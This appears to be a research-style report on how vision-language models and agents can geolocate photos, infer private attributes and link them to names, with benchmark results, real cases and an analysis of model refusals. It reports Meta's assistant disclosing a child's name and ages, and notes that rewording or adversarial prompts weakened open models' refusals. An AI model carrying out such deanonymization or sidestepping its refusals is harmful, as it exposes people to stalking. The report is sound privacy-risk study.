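| 1 | No | Yes | Where someone was |
| 2 | Yes | No | Where a household lives |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Both |

Levels 1 and 3 each divide into selfies and other photos. A separate class covers reflections in surfaces such as car bodies and glass, bringing the total to six categories.

The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba for the address in each photo. They compared the models with 268 crowd workers who had little or no experience of locating photos. The main measure is the share of all photos placed within 1,850 feet (564 m) of their true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation". A refusal counts as a miss.

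| | Gave a usable answer | Median error of those answers | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

The best models were about three times as likely as the crowd workers to guess within 564 m of the true location. GPT-4o's small median error is misleading, because it answered only about one photo in eight, presumably the easiest ones. Anthropic's models answered fewer than a quarter of the photos.

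To combine how often a model answers with how accurate it is, Luo and colleagues propose a measure called GLARE:

GLARE = H(V) + V × log₂(A / (π × median error × mean error))

V is the share of photos the model answers, A is the Earth's land area, and H(V) is the information, at most 1 bit, in whether the model answers at all. The logarithm counts how many times an answer halves the area left to search, with each halving worth one bit. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 17 bits and the crowd workers about 13 (the paper reports these figures multiplied by 100). The gap of nearly 4 bits corresponds to a search area about 15 times smaller for Gemini.

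Photos of homes, where a leak could do the most lasting harm, were harder to locate. The models' accuracy within 564 m fell by 11.1 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by another 2.8 at Level 3. These results may overstate the risk from a typical snapshot, because the researchers deliberately included clues such as house numbers and licence plates. They could also understate it, because the models had no search tools in most of the tests. In a separate test on 50 street views from across the United States, o3 placed 17 within 564 m with web search and eight without it.

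### Newer models and other kinds of photo

Shi and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location. They gave two models web search and had them work from the country down to the street. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%.

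*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on 4,536 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The table shows the best general-purpose model in each of five studies.

| Study | Photos | Best model | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 city panoramas | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% |
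| Wang and colleagues | 1,080 Korean street views | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% |
| Jin, Li and Sun | 500 European dashcam photos | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 everyday outdoor photos | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 4,536 Flickr photos | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0% on one set of photos and 15.9% on another, so scores depend heavily on the choice of photos. Zhang and Cheng's panoramas were relatively easy, since each showed the view in four directions from a spot near the centre of a large city. The table can't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026 because no two studies used the same photos.

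Jiang and colleagues also found a testing flaw that had made general-purpose models look less capable than specialised systems. Many specialised systems compare a photo with a database of pictures with known locations. For about three-quarters of the Flickr test photos, the standard database contained other pictures by the same photographer, often from the same area. These systems were partly recognising the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place.

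When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the database, the share of photos that the leading specialised system located within 1 km fell from 32.7% to 12.1%. Removing the same number of pictures mostly at random lowered it only to 25.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't use the database, so its score stayed the same and it moved from third place to first. Anyone trying to locate a stranger's photo may therefore do better with an ordinary chat model than with a specialised system.

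### What a caption adds

People rarely post a photo without text. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, KoreaGEO, tests models on each of its 1,080 street views with no caption, with an ordinary caption about daily life, and with a caption that reveals the location, as a check-in post would. The table shows how often four of the ten models guessed within 1 km of the true location.

| Model | No caption | Ordinary caption | Location-revealing caption |
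|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| o3 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Ordinary captions helped some models and misled others, perhaps because a phrase like "a convenience store near a subway" fits thousands of places. Captions that revealed the location greatly helped nearly all the models. The benchmark doesn't test these captions without the photo, so it isn't clear how much the photo added.

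Residential areas were among the hardest places to locate precisely. Models also tended to mistake other cities for Seoul. On average, they placed 13.6% of rural scenes within 20 km of their true location, compared with 37.4% of urban ones.

### What does one kilometre mean for someone's safety?

A guess within 1 km leaves an area of about three square kilometres to search. The number of homes in it depends on how densely people live there:

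homes ≈ π × radius² × homes per square kilometre

In a city district with 2,000 homes per square kilometre, a 1 km radius covers about 6,300 homes. California's 564 m radius covers about 2,000, and a 100 m radius covers about 60. In a rural area with five homes per square kilometre, a 1 km radius covers only about 16. Models locate rural photos less often, but a correct guess there exposes people more.

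These counts are only a starting point, because someone who has found the right neighbourhood can compare the photo with online street imagery until a front door matches. The danger also depends on what the person searching already knows. If Clara Whitmore had moved to escape a violent ex-partner, the name of her new town might be enough to find her, because the ex-partner would know that she is a teacher and a small town has few schools. But a photo that reveals which city square she visited last summer may do her no harm.

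### From a location to a name

Suppose Whitmore posts a photo of her front garden under a pseudonym. A stranger would have to complete five steps to learn her name. The first probability below comes from Shi and colleagues' result for Gemini 3 Flash, and the others are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbourhood | 26% | 26% |
| Find the house | 40% | 10% |
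| Establish that the person who posted the photo lives there | 70% | 7% |
| Find out who lives at the address | 50% | 4% |
| Pick the right resident | 50% | 2% |

Any step in this chain can fail. On KoreaGEO, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed only 3.5% of photos without captions within 100 m, so finding the building usually takes more work. A house number would help, but *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) notes that models struggle to recognise specific details such as home addresses in images. The building might also be a block of flats or a friend's house. Whitmore's holiday photo would lead to a harbour where she doesn't live. DoxBench and KoreaGEO measure only the distance from the true location, so they give no success rates for the later steps.

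Someone who already knows Whitmore's name and wants her address can stop after the third step. Based on the figures in the table, that would work about 7% of the time, nearly four times as often as continuing through the steps to find a name. Posting photos of one's home is therefore riskier from a named account than from an anonymous one.

A photo can also lead to an account without revealing a location. For Flickr photos whose photographers had other pictures in the database, Jiang and colleagues found that the closest match came from the same photographer's account 23.2% of the time. They would expect 14.2% if the search ignored who took each picture. The effect is modest, and the developers built the system for another purpose, but another picture in the same account might include a name.

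### Guessing facts about someone who isn't in the picture

A photo can reveal a person's attributes without showing the person. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, a forum site where people usually post under pseudonyms. They labelled what each photo revealed about the person who posted it, using web searches where necessary. They then checked the labels against the person's last 100 comments and dropped any that didn't fit. Of the 554 labels that remained, fewer than 10% came from photos that showed any part of a person.

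GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, got 77.6% of the labels right overall and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. In one example, it inferred from a Green Bay Packers logo in a student's room that the student lived in Wisconsin.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Where the person lives | 77 | 87.0% |
| Where the photo is from | 92 | 79.3% |
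| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Has a partner | 26 | 69.2% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |

For the two location scores, an answer only had to name the right country to count as correct. When the researchers required the right city or state wherever the label included one, the scores fell to 58.4% for where the person lives and 34.8% for where the photo is from.

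Tömekçe and colleagues labelled only attributes that they could work out from the photo, so GPT-4V was asked only questions with a known answer. The overall figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of photos expose their owners. Someone with an arbitrary photo wouldn't know which attributes it reveals, and would get more wrong guesses.

Combining several guesses narrows the search but makes it more likely that at least one guess is wrong. A town of 20,000 might have 10,000 women, including 1,250 in their thirties, of whom 25 are teachers. Based on the stricter score for where someone lives, GPT-4V would get location, sex, age and occupation all right about 32% of the time. This assumes that its errors are independent, that the photo contains clues to all four, and that the location is precise enough to identify the town.

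GPT-4V is long out of date, and newer studies measure somewhat different things. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, asked three older open models private questions about 522 everyday photos. The models answered 77% to 94% of the questions, but the study didn't measure how many answers were right. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) compares models with people's intuition, using everyday personal videos instead of photos. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) used photos from 50 volunteers. Its inferences were much less accurate with a few photos of each person than with ten, so a single picture is a fairly weak basis for a profile.

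### Couldn't skilled people already do this?

People were locating photos in this way long before chat models could. In 2019, *The Times* reported that a stalker had found a Japanese singer's address from a reflection in her eyes. Luo and colleagues had this case in mind when they added reflections to DoxBench, but the reasoning models placed only 3.5% of those photos within 564 m. The models of 2025 mostly failed at a task that a determined person could evidently do. DoxBench compares models only with non-experts, so it can't show that they outperform skilled investigators.

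The argument that models make a difference depends more on cost. Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling their photos, which would have cost $1,400 at their institution's rates. GPT-4V labelled them in five minutes for $12. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers also had to work out which attributes each photo revealed, but this extra work is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in cost. Shi and colleagues spent $95 running Gemini 3 Flash on all 525 photos, or about 70 cents for each photo it placed within 1 km.

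Models also reduce the skill needed to locate a photo, though skill still helps. With a plain question and no web search, GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% of Shi and colleagues' photos within 1 km of their true location, less than half as many as with their structured method. The agent in *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) can run reverse image searches and examine parts of a photo separately, but it beat o3 alone by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. An ordinary user of o3 could therefore get most of the benefit without building an agent.

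A model may therefore save effort for a stalker with one target and plenty of time, but not let them do much they couldn't do already. It makes a bigger difference to someone who wouldn't have spent hours on a photo, or who has thousands of them. At Gemini 3 Flash's rates, locating 10,000 photos would cost about $1,800 and place roughly 2,600 of them within 1 km of where they were taken. The other 7,400 would be off by more than that, and the person would still have to find out which estimates were accurate.

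## What changes when images, posts and web search are combined?

Clues that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one, so someone who combines photos, posts and web pages can sometimes identify a person whom no single item would reveal. Vision-language models help by reading the clues and connecting them. The name more often comes from a web page, an index of faces or a relative's post than from the model.

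### Why a few weak clues are enough

In this example, Clara Whitmore lives in a county of a million people, and her photos reveal her employer, town, hobby and rough age. Her bag carries the logo of the county council, which employs 10,000 people, instead of the name of her school. If N is the population and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of it that fit each clue, then

expected number of matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

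The table applies the clues one after another, using invented figures.

| Clue | Share of the county | People left if the clues are independent | People left if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for the county council | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lives in a particular town | 1 in 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Runs regularly | 1 in 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Is in their thirties | 1 in 8 | 2.5 | 20 |

Multiplying the shares is only valid if the clues are independent, meaning that people who fit one clue are no more or less likely than others to fit the next. The clues here are probably not independent. If the council's headquarters are in the town, perhaps 8% of its staff live there, compared with 2% of the county. The council also employs no children and few pensioners, so a quarter of its staff might be in their thirties. With these two corrections, 20 people remain instead of 2.5. Multiplying can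 also overestimate how many people remain if the clues rarely occur together, such as being 25 and playing bowls.

The correct calculation takes each share only among the people who fit all the earlier clues:

expected number of matches = N × P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Someone trying to identify a stranger will rarely know these conditional shares, so any estimate of how many people are left is rough.

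Whitmore is known to fit all four clues, so the 2.5 in the table is roughly the expected number of *other* people who fit them too. The chance that she is the only match is about e^−2.5, or 8%, so the four clues aren't enough to identify her. But if she also appears with a greyhound, and one person in 50 owns one, the expected number of others drops to 0.05 and the chance that she is the only match rises to 95%, even though the greyhound would be useless as a clue by itself.

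*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. A rough calculation for a zip code with 10,000 people gives a similar figure. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so the average person shares theirs with 0.17 others and has an 84% chance of being unique.

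The researchers also measured how additional clues affect matching in real posts. They had language models match what 9,781 Reddit users wrote about films in a large forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones. With 90% of the matches correct, the models found 3.1% of the people who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

But someone who knows that only one council employee in the town fits all the clues still needs a staff page, a running club's results or some other list to connect that description with the name "Clara Whitmore".

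### Linking the records of invented people

The identity-linkage benchmark *MultiPriv* (November 2025) uses 40 fictional people, each with a written profile and ten specially made images, such as portraits, medical reports and vehicle licences.

The benchmark has nine tasks. Four test whether a model can find and read private details in an image, and five test whether it can connect them. In the re-identification task, the model has to assign known details to the right person across several images. In the chained task, it has to complete several steps, such as taking a patient's name from a medical report, finding the vehicle licence with the same name and reading the home address from it. The score for this task is the average share of the chain that the model completes.

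The table shows results for questions in English.

| Model | Re-identification | Chained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 32.8% |

The two OpenAI models scored low largely because they refused many questions, and refusals counted as failures. GPT-5 refused 45% of the questions about connecting details but answered 91% of the rest correctly.

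The benchmark covers more than 50 models, but its main results for connecting details cover only 18. Of these, 11 scored above 80% overall. Size made little difference. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 87.1% and the 32-billion version scored 87.4%, which suggests that the connections weren't very hard to find. Prompting three of the models to work through the evidence step by step raised their scores by five to seven percentage points.

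The advantage of using invented people is that no model could have learned their names in training. Every name came from a document the researchers supplied, so the scores reflect only what the models did with the material they were given.

The scores don't measure how often a model could identify a real stranger. The researchers had already done the hardest part, finding ten images of the same person, and had made sure the details agreed. A real collection would include old addresses, people who share a name, and many photos with no matching document. The benchmark also leaves out web search. Its results are most relevant to someone who already holds mixed records, such as a thief with a stolen phone or an employer with access to staff files.

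### Photo albums and street scenes

A set of photos can reveal more than its individual pictures, because habits and relationships only become visible across several of them. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (May 2025) describes a system called HolmesEye that builds a profile in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes each photo separately.
2. The same kind of model compares the photos in groups of three, looking for recurring objects, places and styles.
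3. A language model combines these notes into a profile and lists the attributes that it can't yet infer.
4. It asks the vision-language model about the missing attributes, then makes its final guesses.

The groups are small because models miss details when they receive many images at once. Three photos per group gave the highest accuracy of the sizes tested.

The study's full dataset has ten photos from each of 251 volunteers, who also reported 12 facts about themselves, including age, occupation, income and personality type. HolmesEye improved average accuracy by 10.8% over the best existing method. It beat human judges by 15.0% on abstract attributes such as personality. It took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 for the human judges.

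These results probably overstate what the system could learn from an ordinary album. The researchers had asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected the attributes, and some volunteers substituted similar pictures from the internet for their own. It is also hard to judge whether an answer is correct for an attribute like "leadership tendency", where the only evidence is the volunteer's own opinion. HolmesEye produces clues like those in the county example, such as an age, a region and an occupation, and someone would still have to look them up in a list to find a name.

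Companies and universities publish open datasets of street recordings in which the same passer-by may appear many times. In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) tested whether written descriptions help match pedestrians between pictures. They had Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, describe each person with phrases such as "black backpack" and "short black hair". They then trained systems to match people using image features, the descriptions, or both.

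In the most realistic tests, researchers trained a system on one dataset and applied it to another. One dataset came from cameras outside a supermarket and the other from cameras on a university campus. The table shows how often the top-ranked picture was of the right person.

| Trained on | Tested on | Image features | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Campus | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
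| Campus | Supermarket | 57.5% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

The paper emphasises the improvement from 7.1% to 10.7% in the first row. However, an older image network scored 9.9% on the same test without any descriptions, so combining images and descriptions gained less than one percentage point over that network. In the second row, adding descriptions cut the success rate by more than half, although the paper's text claims an improvement there too.

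Descriptions of clothes and bags therefore didn't help much, and they would help even less on another day, when the person is wearing something else. Even a successful match only finds another picture of the same unnamed pedestrian.

### Agents that search the web

An agent with web access can search for a person without being given a list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues tested this in February 2026, using only text. Their test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each person had written and removed names, account names and web addresses. An agent then searched the web for someone who fit the summary.

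The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named 25 wrongly and almost always declined to answer for the rest, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of them at a precision of 72% to 90%.

These people were easier to find than most because they hadn't been trying to hide and the summaries could still mention employers and universities. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for other people. If they are right, precision would be lower for people who are harder to find. The agent gave a wrong name for 7.4% of the Hacker News users. If it had the same error rate in a group where it could correctly identify only 10% of people, about 57% of the names it gave would be correct.

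In a more realistic test, Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in interviews published by Anthropic. Anthropic had partly redacted the interviews to protect the participants. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly, and it gave no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has the list of participants, so these matches are less certain than those for Hacker News.

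How much of this success came from the language model and how much from the search engine is hard to tell. A second experiment, which separates the two better, matched 987 LinkedIn profiles with the same people's Hacker News accounts among about 89,000 candidates. The system turned summaries of all the profiles into embeddings and found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. Language models then chose one of the 100 or none, and gave the match a confidence rating.

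| Method | Matches found at 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method using listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then a language model's choice | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The language model's judgement mattered most when the attacker could tolerate very few errors. Embeddings are good at finding people with similar careers but poor at telling which of two similar engineers wrote a set of comments. However, the model could identify the right account only if it was among the 100 it received.

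Adding candidates made the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, the share of people found fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would fall to about 45% with a million.

### Would the same method work from photos?

The later steps would work in much the same way, because they need only a written description. A vision-language model could describe Whitmore from her photos as a teacher and runner who lives in a particular harbour town. An agent could then search for someone who fits that description.

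Photos usually provide less to search for than written posts. Someone's forum comments may state where they studied, which companies they worked for and when they changed jobs. A model has to infer such details from a photo, and it sometimes gets them wrong, as GPT-4V did in Tömekçe and colleagues' study. Wrong details are worse for the search than missing ones because they direct it towards other people.

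Photos also let the agent check a possible match in ways that text does not. It can compare the face in the photo with a portrait on a staff page and reject the wrong person. It may also find a copy of the photo elsewhere online with a caption. These checks could make the agent's answers more precise than they were for text, if its developer allows them.

The 67% success rate for Hacker News users is not an estimate of the rate for photos, which could be much higher or lower for particular groups. The closest evidence from images is Luo and colleagues' test of o3 with web search, which measured only whether the model found a location.

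### Where real systems get the name

In late 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that tried to identify strangers using Meta's camera glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a commercial face search engine. PimEyes returned web pages with similar faces, and a language model read the pages to work out the person's name. The system then looked up the name in people-search databases to find details such as a home address.

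In I-XRAY, PimEyes matched a face to web pages, and those pages contained the person's name. The language model read through the results, which a person would otherwise have had to do, but it didn't have to recognise anybody. If a passer-by had no photos in the PimEyes index, the model would have had nothing to read. I-XRAY was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, so it doesn't provide a reliable success rate.

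Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces and has been fined by European regulators, is developing a similar tool. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* summarises a September 2026 WIRED report on the prototype, called InquiryIQ. An investigator starts with an ordinary Clearview search, which compares a photo with the company's database of images from the public internet. After a possible match, an AI assistant searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates.

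The face database again supplies the identity and the assistant adds to it, so the whole profile depends on the first match. If Clearview's search picks the wrong woman, the assistant may then collect her real job, address and friends. Because these details would be accurate and consistent, the profile could look more convincing than the match alone, even though it describes somebody else. Clearview told WIRED that investigators would have to verify the results and that it hadn't released the tool to police. A useful check would have to return to the original photo, because confirming the woman's job or address wouldn't show that she is the person in it.

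A case involving Meta's assistant did not require a face search. In September 2026, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in a car. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the girl's face was visible, but that Robins hadn't said the girl's name in the video or in other posts on the account. When Robins later opened the video on Facebook, the assistant suggested asking who the child was.

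Robins tried the suggestion, and the assistant named both of her daughters. When she tried further suggestions, it gave their ages, which it had worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn photo their grandmother had shared. In a video quoted in Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026), Robins also describes a message in which the assistant appeared to pinpoint her location. Meta responded that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem behind the suggestions.

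The names seem to have come from relatives' posts. The assistant already knew whose account the video was on, and Facebook's records could connect that account with the grandparents, so it didn't need to recognise the girl's face to find a post naming Robins's children. The answer also included the daughter who wasn't in the video, and she couldn't have been identified from the picture. The assistant may have used the child's apparent age to decide which of the two daughters was in the car, but the reports don't establish this.

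It is also unclear whether a stranger would have seen the same information, because Robins was using her own account and some of her relatives' posts may have been visible only to family. If so, the assistant gathered information she could have found herself by scrolling through years of posts. That would be less serious than revealing the names to anyone who watched the video, though it would still make the information much easier to find.

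Robins's caution couldn't prevent this, because other people had posted the names. A rule against recognising faces might not have prevented it either, because the assistant could have followed the rule and still answered the question from the family's posts.

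## What do developers allow, and do refusals hold?

Commercial chat models often refuse to name people in photos. Refusals held up well in OpenAI's own tests in 2023, but open models tested since have been much less consistent. Refusals also give little protection when the name comes from a badge, a web page or a separate face-recognition system.

### Four possible rules

A developer has to decide which names a model may give, and on what evidence. The table shows how four simple rules would apply to three photos.

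| Rule | Film star, no caption | Clara Whitmore, no caption | Clara Whitmore wearing a legible name badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name nobody | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Name public figures only | Name | Decline | Decline |
| Name people only from visible context | Decline | Decline | Name |
| Name anyone | Name | Name, if the model can | Name |

Developers can also combine rules, for example by letting a model name public figures from their faces and everyone else only from context.

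To apply the public-figures rule, a model must identify someone before it can tell whether they are famous. If it mistakes Whitmore for an actress, it will give the actress's name, which the rule allows. It is also unclear whether people such as local councillors or a police officer in a widely shared video count as public figures. If the model replies "I don't know" about people it doesn't recognise but "I can't help with that" about private people it does, the second reply reveals that it recognised them.

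The context rule suits ordinary tasks such as describing a conference photo or a newspaper page, but it is hard to check whether a model follows it. In *Mandela-Bench*, some models named the original person in a famous photograph even though the researchers had replaced the face. A model could likewise recognize a real photo, name the speaker in it, and then cite the flag behind them as its evidence.

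### GPT-4V in 2023

OpenAI chose something close to the strictest rule when it released GPT-4V, its first widely available chat model with vision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model refused to say who was in a photo or whether two photos showed the same person. It also refused most questions about traits such as age and race, and questions that usually can't be answered from a photo of a person, such as what their job is.

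OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in photos of celebrities, politicians, public servants, and "semi-private" and private individuals. The photos of public figures came from public datasets, and OpenAI used photos of employees for the semi-private and private individuals. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the requests, and its identification accuracy was 0%.

The 0% score came from GPT-4V's refusals and doesn't show that it couldn't recognise anyone. OpenAI measured accuracy by having the model choose among five options, so a model that recognised nobody but always answered would have been right about 20% of the time. OpenAI also measured how well GPT-4V could name prominent people and pick out a person from a reference photo, and the model evidently had some ability to identify people that the refusals suppressed.

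The 98% figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show whether the model protected private people better than celebrities. If a model refused 98% of a million requests to identify someone, it would still answer 20,000, and a wrong name can do as much harm as a right one. OpenAI described its refusals as "fairly broad but imperfect".

The rule did not cover location. OpenAI judged that GPT-4V could usually identify only the city, which limited the risk of it being used to find someone. That assumption is no longer safe because newer models can locate some everyday photos to within a kilometre.

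### What later models refused

In tests since 2023, models haven't always behaved as their developers' written rules require. In Webster and Furon's tests, GPT-4o refused simple requests to name people, although it had learned many of their faces.

A developer's models can be strict about one task and permissive about another. When Luo and colleagues asked where the DoxBench photos were taken, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro usually answered, while Anthropic's models usually didn't. But models from both companies readily linked the records of invented people in *MultiPriv*, a task that OpenAI's GPT-5 often refused.

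OpenAI's newer models are also much more likely to say where a photo was taken. In DoxBench, GPT-4o rarely gave a usable answer, while o3 and GPT-5 usually did. A model that refuses to name someone may therefore still work out where they live.

### Eighteen open models and 200 faces

*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of refusals in open models. "PII" stands for personally identifiable information. The benchmark has photos of 200 subjects, 50 at each of four levels of visibility.

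The researchers ranked 100 people from a celebrity dataset and the web by the number of Google results for their names, then split them into high- and medium-visibility groups. The low-visibility photos show real people for whom a reverse image search found few or no matches. An image generator made the faces in the zero-visibility group.

For each subject, the researchers asked about 20 attributes, ranging from name, age, gender and eye colour to home address, medical conditions, passport number and US social security number. They asked 18 models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, each of the resulting 4,000 questions three times.

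They reported two measures. The refusal rate is the share of questions that a model declined, averaged over three automatic judges. One judge looked for set phrases such as "I cannot", and the other two were language models. The conditional disclosure rate leaves out the refusals:

conditional disclosure rate = answers containing personal information / answers that aren't refusals

The reported disclosure rate fell from 9.10% for highly visible people to 5.34% for low-visibility ones. But these rates seem to be wrongly calculated as shares of all replies, including refusals, rather than of answers alone. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 150 of the 1,000 questions about medium-visibility people, so a single disclosure would be about 0.7% of its answers, but the paper gives a rate of 0.10%, or one in 1,000.

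The last column below corrects for this by dividing each reported rate by the share of replies that weren't refusals. The same judge flagged both the refusals and the disclosures.

| Visibility | Refusal rate | Reported disclosure rate | Estimated share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60.6% | 9.10% | 28% |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.86% | 29% |
| Low | 69.0% | 5.34% | 22% |
| Zero | 66.4% | 6.46% | 24% |

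If this correction is right, the models still disclosed less about less visible people, but much of the drop in the reported rate came from more frequent refusals. The difference was smaller when the models answered.

Shahariar and colleagues suggest that models disclose more about famous people because they memorised facts about them in training. Another possible explanation is the source of the photos. Disclosure rates were almost identical for the high- and medium-visibility groups, which came from the same pool, and dropped for the low-visibility group, whose photos came from a different source. Models may react differently to publicity shots and amateur snapshots even when they recognise nobody. The number of search results is also a rough measure of fame, because a common name gets many results whoever it belongs to.

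The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Refusal rate, high visibility | Refusal rate, low visibility | Reported disclosure, high | Reported disclosure, low | Reported disclosure, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 95.1% | 97.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 69.4% | 79.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 80.0% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 30.0% | 55.6% | 21.0% | 4.6% | 11.2% |
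| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.3% | 32.7% | 26.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

SmolVLM-2B's disclosure fell almost to zero for people who don't exist, which fits the memorisation explanation well. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave personal details roughly equally often at every level, so it probably made most of them up, even for celebrities.

Larger and newer models weren't reliably stricter. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version refused less often than its 8-billion version, and InternVL3.5-8B refused less often than the older InternVL3-8B. Refusal rates depended more on the kind of information requested. On average, the models refused 90% of questions about social security numbers and 80% of those about addresses, but only 40% of those about race. Rewording the questions raised the average disclosure rate at every level of visibility, and some adversarial prompts made certain models much less likely to refuse.

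The researchers also cut replies off after 20 tokens, roughly 15 words. A model that began with a warning and then gave a name might therefore have looked safer than it was.

### Why an address for a synthetic face isn't a leak

In one example, the researchers asked several models for the address of a person with a computer-generated face. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused, and the open model Phi-3.5 replied that the address wasn't visible. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a house number on Walnut Street.

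The model's training data contained many addresses, and it produced a plausible one for a synthetic face. This was not a leak, because a leak reveals a true link between a person and a fact, and the face belonged to no real person. Synthetic faces are a useful control because any personal detail a model gives about them must be invented. The address could still belong to somebody, and someone who believed the answer might go there.

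The researchers checked how often the models were right about real people, using a sample of 100 questions about names and birth dates at each level of visibility. The models gave the correct detail for seven of the questions about highly visible people, two about medium-visibility people, and none at the two lower levels. The result for low-visibility people is weak evidence, because the researchers had no true details to compare the answers with. But correct answers were rare even for the most visible people, so the disclosure rate mostly shows how willing a model is to give an answer that looks like personal information, and is a poor estimate of how much personal information it knows.

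### Can't identify, or won't?

An ordinary user might see the same reply, such as "I can't identify this person," from a model that can't identify someone and from one that may be able to but declines.

Automatic judges also struggle to identify refusals consistently. For the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B about highly visible people, GPT-4.1-mini counted 27.6% as refusals, the phrase-matching judge 57.1% and Qwen3Guard, a safety model, 82.4%. This is probably because many replies, like Phi-3.5's, explained that the photo didn't contain the answer, which one judge may treat as a refusal and another as an honest reply. The judges agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on a sample from all the models, but they can still differ widely on a single model.

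A refusal leaves the model's association between a face and a name in place. If GPT-4o has learned a politician's face, a new way of asking or a change in policy could make the name available again. Weakening a model's refusals won't help it recognise Whitmore if it has never learned her face, though it may start inventing names. Developers can't tell which of these situations applies from a test that reports only refusals.

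### What a rule about faces misses

A rule against recognising faces applies most directly to associations the model learned in training. It can also cover comparing faces, as OpenAI's rule did when its model refused "same person?" questions. Contextual inference and search are harder to cover, because the model may identify someone without using their face.

Reading the name of Whitmore's school on her bag is the same task as reading a shop sign, which users want a model to do. Finding the school's staff page is an ordinary web search. To keep these steps from leading to her name, a developer would have to judge the purpose of the whole conversation, because each step is harmless in most other conversations.

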